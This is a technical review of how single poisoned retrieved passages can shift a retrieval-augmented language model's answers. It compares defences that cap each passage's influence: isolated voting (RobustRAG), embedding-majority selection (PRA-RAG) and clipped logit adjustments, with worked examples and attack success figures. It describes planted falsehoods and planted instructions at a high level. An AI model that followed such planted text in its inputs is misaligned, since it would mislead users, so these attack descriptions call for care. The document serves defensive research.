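# Limiting how far one retrieved input can shift a language model's output distribution

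## How a retrieved passage changes a model's output, and how influence is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a collection of documents. A retriever finds the texts that best match the question, and the system places them in the model's input alongside the question. The model can then use facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data. AI search engines and many customer-support assistants work this way. However, anyone who can edit a web page or shared wiki that the system searches can get text into the model's input, and one false passage among several true ones can change the answer.

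One family of defences caps how far any single retrieved text can shift the model's output, whatever the text contains. These caps include bounded votes and limits on distance from a trusted model, and comparing them requires a common measure of how far an output has shifted.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The system then picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15.

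Behind each probability stands a logit, a raw score that the network computes for each of the hundred thousand or so tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Writing φ(x) for the logit of token x, and summing over all tokens y,

p(x) = exp(φ(x)) / Σ exp(φ(y))

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as probable.

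Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable tokens. All the calculations below use a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of the world's highest mountain to illustrate an attack that plants the answer "Mount Fuji". Suppose that without any documents the model gives "Everest" a logit of 2 and "Fuji" a logit of 0, and that no other token has a noticeable chance. Softmax then gives Everest e²/(e² + 1), or 88.1%, and Fuji 11.9%. This is the no-retrieval distribution p₀, with logits φ₀. Now the retriever supplies n = 8 passages. Seven are honest and h = 1 is hostile,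 meaning that an attacker controls its content. The hostile passage supports Fuji. With passage i alone in the input, the model's distribution is pᵢ and its logits are φᵢ. The difference φᵢ − φ₀ is the adjustment that passage i makes.

### Why a shared prompt sets no limit

The usual RAG design puts the instruction, the question and all the retrieved passages into one prompt, from which the model computes a single set of logits at each step. Nothing in this computation limits how much weight each passage carries, and the passages have no separate contributions that a system could inspect and trim. Depending on its wording, one of eight passages may barely change the logits or may outweigh the other seven together. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, this design answered 69% of questions correctly with clean passages, but Xiang and colleagues could not prove for any of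 them that the answer would hold whatever a corrupted passage contained.

Part of a retrieved passage's effect is visible in attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the experiments of *When Context Bites* (2026), the weight concentrated on the poisoned document at the expense of the factual ones. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) traces the effect to a few tokens, which in one case drew more attention than many of the benign passages drew in total. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an output, so the direct test is to change the passages and measure how the output probabilities change.

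### Removal and replacement

A passage's influence is how far removing it, or replacing it with other text, shifts the next-token distribution when the rest of the input stays the same.

Replacing a passage can shift the distribution more than removing one, because a replacement is a removal followed by an insertion. Suppose seven honest passages put Everest 3 logits ahead. Adding an eighth honest passage would raise the lead to 4, and adding the hostile one instead would lower it to 2. Removing either passage changes the lead by 1, but replacing one with the other changes it by 2. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), the effect of a replacement is at most the effect of removing the original passage plus that of removing its replacement, so a limit on removal implies a limit twice as large on replacement.

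Guarantees can differ depending on whether a passage's influence is measured by removing it or by replacing it. Most retrievers return a fixed number of passages, so a planted document that is retrieved displaces an honest one, which makes the attack a replacement. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025), a method for generating text from confidential documents without exposing any one of them, measures a passage's effect by replacing it with an empty string. Its bound doubles if the replacement is arbitrary text.

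### Three distances, and the margin

Let p be the distribution without a passage and q the distribution with it. For example, suppose the hostile passage, alone in the prompt, raises Fuji's logit from 0 to 4 while Everest's stays at 2. Fuji now leads by 2, so the two probabilities swap.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|, and ranges from 0 to 1. It equals the largest change in the probability of any event. At a distance of 0.05, no kind of next token, such as the name of a wrong mountain, has become more than five percentage points more or less likely.

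Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), is the average log-ratio between the token probabilities with the passage (q) and without it (p), weighted by q. It measures how much evidence one token gives, on average, that the passage was in the prompt. If it is near zero, an observer would need to see many tokens to tell. KL divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite if a token has zero probability without the passage but not with it. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing p and q with their average, and it never exceeds ln 2. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses it to compare search methods.

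The largest log-ratio is the maximum of |ln(q(x)/p(x))| over all tokens x. If it equals ε, every token's probability has changed by at most a factor of e^ε. Differential privacy, a standard from privacy research, limits the same quantity by requiring that adding or deleting one record change the probability of any outcome by at most that factor.

The three measures differ most for rare tokens. Suppose a passage raises the probability of one token, such as the start of a fraudulent web address, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and lowers the probabilities of all other tokens proportionally.

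| Measure | Everest and Fuji trade places | Rare token becomes 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.762 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence | 1.52 | 0.004 |
| Largest log-ratio | 2 | 4.6 |

A limit on the largest log-ratio is the strictest of the three. If no log-ratio exceeds ε, their average cannot either, so KL is at most ε. Total variation is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Let A be the set of tokens that gain probability. Then q(A) ≤ e^ε p(A), and for the remaining tokens 1 − p(A) ≤ e^ε (1 − q(A)). The gap q(A) − p(A) is widest when both hold with equality, which gives the formula. The Everest-Fuji flip reaches this bound exactly. A limit on KL also limits total variation, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. No comparable bounds hold in the other direction. In the rare-token case, total variation is only 0.001 even though the token's probability rises a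 hundredfold.

Whether a shift changes the answer depends on the margin, which is the top token's lead over the runner-up. In the no-retrieval example, the margin is 2 in logits and 0.762 in probability. Under greedy decoding, a passage that raises Fuji's logit by 1.9 leaves the answer unchanged, but one that raises it by 2.1 changes the answer to Fuji. Under sampling, the 1.9 increase raises Fuji's chance from 11.9% to 47.5%.

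If a passage can change each logit by at most a, the worst it can do is lower the top token's logit by a and raise the runner-up's by a, so the greedy choice stays the same whenever the gap between them without the passage exceeds 2a. Similarly, if a passage can shift the output distribution by at most δ in total variation, the most likely token stays the same whenever its probability lead exceeds 2δ. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, even a tight limit allows one passage to change the greedy choice.

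### One passage can be enough

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how altered passages affect a system small enough to run on a laptop. The system used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and retrieved three passages per question. The 37 distinct questions were mostly about well-known entities. After retrieval, a program rewrote passages by rule, swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply that it did not have enough information. The paper's "fooled rate" is the share of initially correct answers that stopped being correct after the program altered the passages. It was 0.4% with no passage altered, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with all three. With so few questions, these estimates are quite uncertain, and the 95% interval for a single altered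 passage runs from 25.0% to 47.6%.

A model counts as fooled even if it abstains instead of repeating the falsehood. With one altered passage, only 10.8% of answers contained the planted value.

These figures replace an earlier version's, which had a faulty baseline. The formula for the number of passages to corrupt never returned zero, so the row Fasolino published as clean contained one corrupted passage. The new zero row consists of 418 runs in which the program tried to alter a passage and found nothing it could change. Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of the three rules because they had delivered different amounts of corruption. When the program was meant to change a number in all three passages, it did so in 6% of runs.

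Two controls help explain the results. When the model had no passages and was told to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of questions correctly, compared with 77.6% with clean passages. When it had three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. The no-retrieval distribution offered no protection under the prompt to answer only from the passages, even though it favoured the right answer most of the time.

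A carefully written false passage misleads a model more often than a rule-based edit does. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by planting one document per question in the collections behind three question sets and having the retriever return five documents. On average, the attacker's answer appeared in 87.0% of outputs on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. A separate test, using questions that GPT-3.5 could answer unaided, found that raising the share of correct documents in the prompt helped much less against carefully written falsehoods than against crude ones. Crudely falsified documents succeeded 32% of the time when half the documents were correct, and 9% when three quarters were. After the attack rewrote them, the same falsehoods succeeded 61% and 45% of the time.

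Newer models resist this attack better. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) found that it succeeded in 29% to 47% of cases on GPT-5.5, depending on the question set. The strongest single-document attack they compared still succeeded in 69% to 91% of cases on that model. Attacks can also work without planting facts. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), on nearly all of 11 datasets, one malicious document made most of the 11 models tested answer "Yes" regardless of the question.

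Success rates like those of Chang and Zhurekbay count any output that contains the attacker's answer, which overstates the attack's success. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) rescored 100 HotpotQA outputs produced after one passage was planted. Sixty contained the planted answer, but a language model judge found that 35 endorsed it and 9 were unclear. By the string count, one planted passage was usually enough. When Dahal and Xiong planted five and the attack worked, one of the five alone reproduced the result in 91 of 92 cases on Natural Questions and in all 96 on HotpotQA.

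Honest passages can change the output just as much, which is the purpose of retrieval. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026), deleting the one passage that supported the answer lowered the rate of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points, while deleting another passage of similar length made no clear difference. All 64 questions had already shown this pattern, so the figure is an extreme. A cap on how far a hostile passage can shift the output would also limit a supporting passage like this one.

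### Measuring influence in practice

Researchers measure influence by rerunning a model with part of its input removed. This shows the effect of one existing text, but it doesn't establish a limit on the effect of text an attacker might write later, which a cap must do.

Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, define a metric called context influence. For each token the model produced, they compute its log-probability with the full context and with some part removed, then sum the absolute differences over the whole answer. If the model produced "Fuji" in the worked case above, that token's context influence would be 2. Because the metric covers only the tokens the model produced, its value at each step can be smaller than the largest log-ratio but never larger.

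For news summaries, the total influence on Llama 3 8B averaged 64.6 over answers of at most 50 tokens when the entire article was removed. This is at least 1.3 per token, or a factor of about 3.6 in probability. For medical questions, the total was 37.0. In a smaller model, influence was greatest in the first ten tokens. A model trained on medical abstracts showed less influence from such abstracts than a similar model trained without them. The method needs the full output distribution, which restricts it to open models, and Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that it does not adjust for how uncertain the model is.

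Large shifts among tokens that were never likely to appear can distort any measure of influence. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one word at a time and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions with and without it. To identify the words that matter, it adds a condition on the top-ranked token, which ties the shift to the word the model generated.

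Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, measure influence from sampled answers, without needing probabilities. They estimate semantic entropy, which measures how widely several answers to the same question differ in meaning. A passage's Influence Score is the semantic entropy with all passages in the prompt minus the semantic entropy with that passage alone. For 3,000 wrong answers, each produced by planting one false document among five, the planted document had the highest score in 86% of cases and was always among the top three. Asking the model to name its main source did nearly as well, with 73% to 87% across models and question sets, compared with 77% to 92% for the score. The method takes 2k + 1 queries for k passages, or 17 for the eight in the mountain example.

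The entropy with all passages is the same whichever passage is being scored, so the ranking depends only on how confident the model is with each passage alone. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the model is confident in. If the answer flips from Everest at 88.1% to Fuji at 88.1%, the entropy difference is zero.

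## Reading passages separately and giving each one bounded vote

A shared prompt mixes the passages' contributions together, so a system has to separate them before it can limit each one. It can do this by isolation, which means running the model once per passage, with only the question and that passage, to obtain a distribution pᵢ for each. A hostile passage then cannot change the distributions from the honest passages. The system can combine all the distributions by a rule that limits how much each one counts.

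### Separating passages inside one prompt

A measure that takes less computation keeps the single prompt but stops the passages from affecting each other. Normally, attention makes the model's internal representation of a later passage depend on the earlier ones. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) changes the attention mask so that the tokens of a passage draw only on the instructions and on earlier tokens of the same passage. On 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, with one hostile passage among five, this reduced the share of Llama-8B's outputs containing the attacker's answer from 41% to 17%. With two hostile passages, the share fell only from 52% to 39%. The mask also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, but a short round of fine-tuning restored it.

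In the test with one hostile passage, that passage came last, so it couldn't have altered the representations of the honest passages before it, even without the mask. The gain must have come from blocking the flow of information from the honest passages to the hostile one. Dekel and colleagues report similar results with the hostile passage in other positions.

The mask doesn't cap a passage's influence, because every token of the answer still draws on all the passages at once, with no limit on the share of attention any one of them receives.

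### How RobustRAG counts the votes

RobustRAG, a defence proposed by Xiang and colleagues, has the model read each passage on its own. One version extracts keywords from the separate answers and keeps those that recur. The other, secure decoding aggregation, builds the answer by combining the next-token probabilities from each passage.

1. Split the retrieved passages into groups. The default is one passage per group. Start with an empty answer.
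2. For each passage, compute the probability that the model, given that passage alone, would reply "I don't know". The prompt tells it to do so if it finds no relevant information. Discard the passage if this probability is at least γ, which Xiang and colleagues set to 0.99.
3. For each remaining passage, run the model on the question, that passage and the answer so far, and record the next-token distribution pᵢ.
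4. Add the distributions together token by token, and find the two tokens with the highest sums.
5. If the top token leads the runner-up by more than a threshold η, append it to the answer. Otherwise, append the fallback token, which is the one the model picks from the question and the answer so far without any passage.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the model ends the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

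The filter in step 2 is lenient. A passage that makes the model 90% likely to say "I don't know" still passes, and its run adds about 0.9 to the first token of that answer. If five of the eight passages in the mountain example are irrelevant in this way and the other three each give Everest 0.9, abstaining wins 4.5 to 2.7. An attacker can easily write a passage that passes the filter, but can't get an honest passage discarded, because the system checks each passage separately.

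Reading passages separately isolates them only within a single decoding step. All the runs share the answer generated so far, so a malicious passage that changes one token also changes the input to the runs on clean passages at the next step. A proof about the whole answer therefore has to cover every partial answer that an attack could produce.

The votes are for individual tokens rather than whole answers. If four uncorrupted passages lead the model to begin with "Mount" and four with "Everest", the two tokens tie even though all eight passages support the same answer. Xiang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt to keep the format of the answers consistent.

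### The most that one passage can add

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one passage adds at most 1 to any token's sum, whatever text the passage contains. The probabilities in pᵢ also total 1, so a passage that adds 1 to Fuji adds nothing to any other token. An extra passage can therefore change one token's lead over another by at most 1, and h extra passages can change it by at most h.

In the previous section's terms, this caps total variation distance. Dividing the sums by n gives the average distribution. Replacing one passage changes one of the n terms, and the distance between two distributions is at most 1, so the average moves by at most 1/n. With eight passages, that limit is 0.125. In the earlier example, where the hostile passage was the only one in the prompt, it moved the distribution by 0.762.

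Now suppose each honest passage gives Everest 0.9 and Fuji 0.05, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other tokens, and each hostile passage gives Fuji 1, the maximum. If h = 3 of the 8 passages are hostile, Everest receives 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and Fuji receives 5 × 0.05 + 3 = 3.25, so the answer stays Everest. If h = 4, Everest receives 3.6 and Fuji receives 4.2, so the answer changes to Fuji.

More generally, if each honest passage puts the right token ahead by m, that token wins when (n − h)m > h, which means h < nm/(1 + m). In this example m is 0.85, so h must be below 3.68. If the honest passages favored the right token only slightly, with m = 0.1, the limit would be 0.73, and a single hostile passage could outvote seven honest ones.

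### The certificate

A certificate has to cover texts that nobody has written yet. Xiang and colleagues start from the honest passages. When an attacker gets h texts into the top n results, they push out the h lowest-ranked honest passages, and n − h remain. Let L be the lead of the top token over the runner-up in the sums from those remaining passages. Since h hostile passages can add at most h to either token, the attacker can move the lead anywhere between L − h and L + h, which leaves four cases:

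- If L > h + η, the lead stays above η under the worst attack, and the system always appends the top token.
- If L ≤ η − h, no attack can lift any token's lead above η, and the system always appends the fallback token.
- If L ≤ h − η, the attacker may be able to put a token of their choice far enough ahead to win. Any token is possible and the certificate fails.
- For any other L, the result is either the top token or the fallback token. The attacker may be able to decide which, but can't introduce a third.

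For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0, so the top token is guaranteed if L exceeds h and nothing is guaranteed otherwise. For biographies they used η = 1 and η = 4. If η is at least h, the case where nothing is guaranteed can occur only in an exact tie. With one hostile passage and η = 4, a lead above 5 guarantees the top token, a lead of 3 or less guarantees the fallback token, and any other lead allows either.

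The threshold helps if the model's answer without retrieval is correct. In the mountain example with h = 4, the four honest passages give Everest a lead of 3.4, and the attack turns this into a lead of 0.6 for Fuji. The attack therefore succeeds with η = 0. With η = 4, Fuji's lead is too small, so the system falls back on the no-retrieval token, which is Everest. If the no-retrieval answer were wrong, an attacker could narrow the correct answer's lead until the system fell back on the wrong one. A high threshold can also discard useful evidence when there is no attack. If only four of the eight passages were useful, their lead of 3.4 would not clear η = 4, and the system would answer as if it had retrieved nothing.

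To certify a whole answer, the procedure starts from the empty answer and extends it one token at a time. Where either the top or the fallback token is possible, it follows both, so ten such steps can produce 1,024 answers. It scores every answer and keeps the lowest score. In question answering, the score is 1 if the reference answer appears in the text and 0 if not, and certified accuracy is the share of questions whose lowest score is 1. Some biographies produced more than 1,000 possible texts, and in a few experiments Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100 of them. Those figures are estimates rather than proofs, because a sample can miss the worst text.

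The procedure requires the correct answer and a set of passages that are all honest, so it is suited to evaluating the defence on a benchmark. An operator answering live questions has neither, but can use the same arithmetic for a weaker check. If the lead over all n passages exceeds 2h + η, then removing any h of them leaves a lead above h + η, and replacing those h with any other texts could not have changed the token. Eight honest passages produce a lead of 6.8, which passes this check for h = 3 when η is 0. If the check holds at every token, the answer is stable, but it may still be wrong.

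### Why useful honest passages must outnumber hostile ones

Even if every honest passage gives the right token a probability of 1, the condition (n − h)m > h becomes n − h > h, so hostile passages must be a minority. The same limit applies to any method that sees only the texts. Suppose three passages say the highest mountain is Everest and three equally plausible ones say it is Fuji. An attacker could have written the Fuji passages in a world where Everest is highest, or the Everest passages in a world where Fuji is highest. The method sees the same six texts in both worlds, so it has to give the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them.

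A system needs information from outside the passages to break the tie. Xiang and colleagues set aside the model's own knowledge because, they argue, a system with reliable knowledge wouldn't need retrieval. They also set aside search rank and dates because an attacker can manipulate them. *Through the Stealth Lens* likewise treats a guarantee against a hostile majority as impossible without external ground truth.

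Irrelevant passages don't count towards the majority because they add nothing to the right answer. If only one of ten passages supports the right answer, with a lead of 0.85, one hostile passage wins by adding 1 to a wrong answer. Two supporting passages give 1.7, which is enough against one hostile passage provided the rest don't vote for something else. *Through the Stealth Lens* explicitly assumes that at least two honest passages support the correct answer. This kind of vote therefore doesn't protect facts that appear in only one source.

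The experiments show the same limit. With ten passages, certified accuracy fell as the number of hostile ones rose and reached zero at five.

### What the tests found

Xiang and colleagues drew 100 questions each from RealtimeQA and Natural Questions, plus 50 requests for biographies, and used Google Search to retrieve ten passages for each. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. The certificates below allow for one hostile passage among the ten.

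RobustRAG's headline result, from the keyword version with Mistral, is 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy on RealtimeQA. Ordinary RAG reached 69% and had no certified accuracy. The version of RobustRAG that adds up probabilities reached 62% and 37%.

| Model and question set | No retrieval | Summed probabilities, no attack | Summed probabilities, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
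| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 8% | 62% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 30% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 2% | 61% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 10% | 53% | 36% |

Hostile passages cannot lower the accuracy in the first column, because the model there ignores retrieved text. RobustRAG's certified accuracy is far above this baseline on RealtimeQA, whose questions concern recent events. With Mistral on Natural Questions, it is no better than the baseline, and RobustRAG's benefit is its 62% accuracy when nobody attacks.

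Biographies show a similar pattern. A language model scored them out of 100, and Mistral's averaged 78.4 with ordinary RAG and 59.4 without retrieval. RobustRAG scored 71.2 at η = 1 and 63.4 at η = 4, so the higher threshold lost most of the gain from retrieval. The certified scores, 45.6 and 51.2, are both below Mistral's score without retrieval, and the 45.6 is one of the estimates from sampled texts. Llama 2 had learned much less about these people and scored 19.6 without retrieval, well below its certified scores of about 40.

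Xiang and colleagues also ran two attacks, one planting a false statement and the other an instruction to give the attacker's answer. For the question sets, they repeated the hostile text ten times within the passage. The planted instruction succeeded against ordinary RAG with Llama 2 on 97% of RealtimeQA questions and 93% of Natural Questions. With summed probabilities, it succeeded on 5% and 6%. Across both versions of RobustRAG and all three tasks, neither attack succeeded more than 15% of the time.

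Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA under these attacks was 56% to 57%, about 20 points above the certified figure. The certificate allows for an attacker who can make the model produce any distribution, such as a probability of 1 for an arbitrary token. A real passage may be unable to do that. It's also possible that a stronger attack than these two would close some of the gap.

The figures depend on the assumption that hostile passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones. If the attacker can instead rewrite any one of the original ten, including the highest-ranked, Mistral's certified accuracy falls from 37% to 23% on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions.

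The keyword version of RobustRAG did less well in later tests. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with RobustRAG, tested it on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o-mini. Without an attack, it did worse than ordinary RAG in five of six comparisons on RealtimeQA and Natural Questions, usually by six to ten points, and its biographies with GPT-4o-mini scored 61.2 instead of 81. When the last of the ten passages contained a planted instruction, ordinary RAG's biographies fell to 9.8, while RobustRAG's stayed at 61.4. Shen and colleagues attribute the losses without an attack to the information discarded by voting on either keywords or token probabilities, though they tested only keywords.

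Isolation is a problem for questions that require several passages, because no single run contains all the necessary facts. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. HotpotQA consists of such questions. When Dahal and Xiong planted one passage among those for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, their adaptation of the keyword version removed the attacker's answer from 15 outputs and introduced it into 15 others, by a string count. On Natural Questions, it reduced the number of outputs containing that answer by a net 22 in 100, and the number that their language model judge classified as endorsing it fell from 42 to 20. With five planted passages competing for five places in the prompt, there was no honest majority to recover. Among the defended answers the judge could classify, 57% on Natural Questions and 71% on HotpotQA endorsed the falsehood.

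### Group size and cost

Putting several passages in each run lets the model combine them, but leaves fewer votes. Splitting n passages into groups of w gives n/w groups, rounded up, and one hostile passage can corrupt its whole group. In the mountain example, pairing the eight passages gives four votes. If each honest pair favours Everest by 0.85, Everest still wins with one corrupted pair but can lose with two, so the vote tolerates one hostile passage instead of three. With all eight passages in one group, the system is ordinary RAG.

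With Mistral on RealtimeQA, grouping passages in threes removed the seven-point accuracy loss relative to ordinary RAG, and some answers could still be certified, though fewer. Certification also takes more work because an inserted passage shifts the ones after it into different groups, so the procedure has to check every position where a hostile passage could land and keep the worst result. Retrieving more passages also adds votes. Both clean and certified accuracy rose as Xiang and colleagues increased the number of passages from 2 to 20, but the gains were smaller beyond 10 because lower-ranked passages tend to add little relevant information.

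Reading passages separately takes one model run per passage for every token, plus a run without passages whenever the system uses the fallback. With ten passages, that is ten or eleven runs instead of one, though each run reads a much shorter prompt. On a single A100 GPU with Mistral, the summed-probability method took 1.16 to 2.87 times as long as ordinary RAG. The time depended largely on how many worked examples the prompt included, since every run must reread them.

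Summing probabilities costs much more with models available only through a commercial interface. Xiang and colleagues didn't try it on GPT-3.5 because the interface returned the probabilities for only one token per call, and each call had to process the whole prompt again. A 50-token answer from ten passages would take 500 calls.

### PRA-RAG: a bound on an embedding

A vote on probabilities limits the output directly. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound earlier, on the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. This lets the method generate the answer with a single run of the model.

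PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It joins the three embeddings in each set into one long vector and measures the distance between two sets as the angle between their vectors. For each set, it finds the smallest angle that includes more than half of all the sets, then selects the set with the smallest such angle. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in the selected set, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and gives the model this average instead of their text.

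The guarantee holds because any two majorities of the same 56 sets share at least one member. Let R be an angle around the original selection that still contains more than half the sets after any permitted attack. The method picks the selection with the smallest angle that contains a majority, so the selection after the attack has a majority within an angle of at most R. A set that belongs to both majorities is within R of both selections, so by the triangle inequality the selections are at most 2R apart. Finding the ideal centre takes a lot of computation, and the approximation that Tan and colleagues use loosens the bound to 3R.

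The guarantee requires a majority of the sets to contain no hostile passage. One hostile passage leaves 35 of the 56 sets clean, but two leave only 20. With these settings, the guarantee therefore covers one hostile passage among the eight, whereas the vote in the mountain example withstood three.

The theorem limits the angle between the long vectors, but the model receives a weighted average, and the proof doesn't limit how far a change in that average can shift the next-token probabilities. A text that names Fuji as the highest mountain may have an embedding close to that of a text naming Everest, so a small angle wouldn't rule out a different answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5-mini don't accept embeddings, so Tan and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to turn the average back into text, which adds another step that the theorem doesn't cover.

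The bounds are also too loose to mean much. Under attack, the average bound ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees) across models, datasets and attacks, and two vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero. Models with smaller bounds also didn't always have fewer successful attacks, although Tan and colleagues describe a smaller bound as a sign of this. On HotpotQA with planted false passages, Vicuna 7B had a bound of 1.87 and no successful attacks, while Qwen3 8B had a bound of 0.95 and a success rate of 9%.

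Tan and colleagues also state that their method doesn't need honest and hostile embeddings to be clearly separated. Their inequality holds without that separation, but their appendix assumes it to conclude that the selected set contains only honest passages, and the answer's protection depends on that conclusion.

The case for PRA-RAG is therefore empirical. Across six models, three question sets and four attacks, each with one hostile passage in eight, no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time. On Natural Questions with Mistral, PRA-RAG reduced the success rate of planted falsehoods from 46% with ordinary RAG to 1%, and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. In the same test, RobustRAG's keyword version let 9% of attacks through but answered 66% of questions correctly. It took 27 seconds per question, compared with 6 for PRA-RAG.

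## A fixed norm budget on each passage's logit adjustment

A vote on probabilities automatically limits each passage's influence because no probability exceeds 1, but logits have no upper limit. Suppose a system averaged the logits from the eight separate runs in the mountain example. Without retrieval, Everest's logit is 2. Each of the seven honest passages raises it to 3, while the hostile passage lowers it to -10 and raises Fuji's from 0 to 12. Everest's average would be 1.375 and Fuji's 1.5, so the hostile passage would outweigh the seven honest ones. A norm budget prevents this by limiting the size of each passage's adjustment before averaging.

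### The formula

InvisibleInk, the privacy method from Vinod and colleagues, computes the logits of the next token as

φ = φ₀ + (1/n) Σ clip_C(φᵢ − φ₀)

where the sum runs over the n passages. For each token of the answer, the system does the following:

1. Run the model on the question and the answer so far, without any passages, to get φ₀.
2. Run it again once per passage to get each φᵢ.
3. Subtract φ₀ from φᵢ to get passage i's adjustment, a list with one number for every token.
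4. Replace every number above C with C and every number below −C with −C, and leave the rest alone.
5. Average the n clipped lists and add the average to φ₀.
6. Apply softmax and choose a token.

With eight passages, the model runs nine times per token. A norm measures the size of a list. The norm used here is the list's largest absolute value, and step 4 keeps it at or below the budget C. Vinod and colleagues call this way of clipping DClip.

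Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but it can change the result of clipping. If a passage raised Everest's logit by 6 and all the others by 5, Everest would become more likely. Clipping with C = 1 would reduce every adjustment to 1, which would keep the passage within the cap but remove its evidence for Everest. A system can avoid this loss by using log-probabilities instead of logits, which makes each adjustment the log-ratio ln(pᵢ/p₀).

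### Why clip the difference

In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) clip the logits φᵢ themselves. They shift each run's logits so that the top token's logit is C, raise any logit below −C to −C, and average the results. They found that without the shift, C had to be twice as large to leave the distribution undistorted.

Raw logits cover a wide range. *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (2024) clips the logits of FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model, to between −19.23 and 7.48. Much of this spread reflects general knowledge of language, such as which word-pieces cannot come next, and a small C destroys that knowledge. Suppose 100,000 tokens other than Everest and Fuji each have a logit of −20, which gives them a combined probability of about 0.002%. With C = 1, the method of Amin and colleagues puts Everest at 1 and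 every other token at −1. There are so many other tokens that Everest's probability falls from 88% to 0.007%, and the model produces gibberish. With C = 8, Everest's probability is still 87%.

DClip avoids this because φ₀ already contains the general knowledge and is never clipped. In a text that Vinod and colleagues generated from medical records, the differences φᵢ − φ₀ spanned a range about ten times narrower than the raw logits. A C of about 1 left more than 95% of these differences unchanged. Clipping the raw logits required a C of about 8, and Vinod and colleagues report that Amin and colleagues recommend about 10.

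A smaller C gives a tighter cap. Raw clipping has a weaker guarantee than DClip for the same C. If an empty string replaces a passage, the average still contains the clipped φ₀ in that position, so a logit can move by up to 2C/n. Raw clipping at C = 8 would need 128 passages to match the limit that DClip reaches with eight passages at C = 1.

As C approaches zero, DClip's output approaches the no-retrieval distribution, while raw clipping's output approaches a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

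### What one passage can change

Replacing a passage with an empty string makes its adjustment in the average zero. Every entry in the original adjustment lies between −C and C, so each logit changes by at most C/n.

Removing the passage therefore changes the gap between two tokens' logits by at most 2C/n, so it can't change the greedy choice if the top token leads the next one by more than that. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities equals e raised to the gap, so it changes by at most a factor of e^(2C/n).

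Replacing a passage doubles these limits to 2C/n for a logit and 4C/n for a gap. Removing a passage has the same doubled limits if the system then divides by n − 1 instead of n, because each remaining passage gains weight.

The margin argument also applies outside language models. *Adaptive Test-Time Memory Allocation for Long-Tailed Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2025) uses it for an image classifier that looks up stored examples in a cache. There, the limit depends on how closely the altered entries resemble the query, so less similar entries have less influence.

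In the mountain example with C = 1, each honest passage adjusts Everest by +1 and Fuji by 0. Clipping changes the hostile passage's adjustments from −12 and +12 to −1 and +1. Everest's average adjustment is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75 and Fuji's is 1/8 = 0.125, so the gap is 2 + 0.75 − 0.125 = 2.625 and Everest has a probability of 93.2%. With the hostile passage removed, Everest's average adjustment is 7/8, the gap is 2.875 and the probability is 94.7%. The hostile passage therefore reduces the gap by 0.25, the maximum of 2C/n allowed for one passage.

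As with RobustRAG, an operator can check a token from the observed gap alone. Replacing h passages changes a gap by at most 4Ch/n, which is 0.5h in this case. The observed gap of 2.625 exceeds 2.5, the most that five replacements could change it, so replacing up to five passages could not have changed this token, given the same answer so far.

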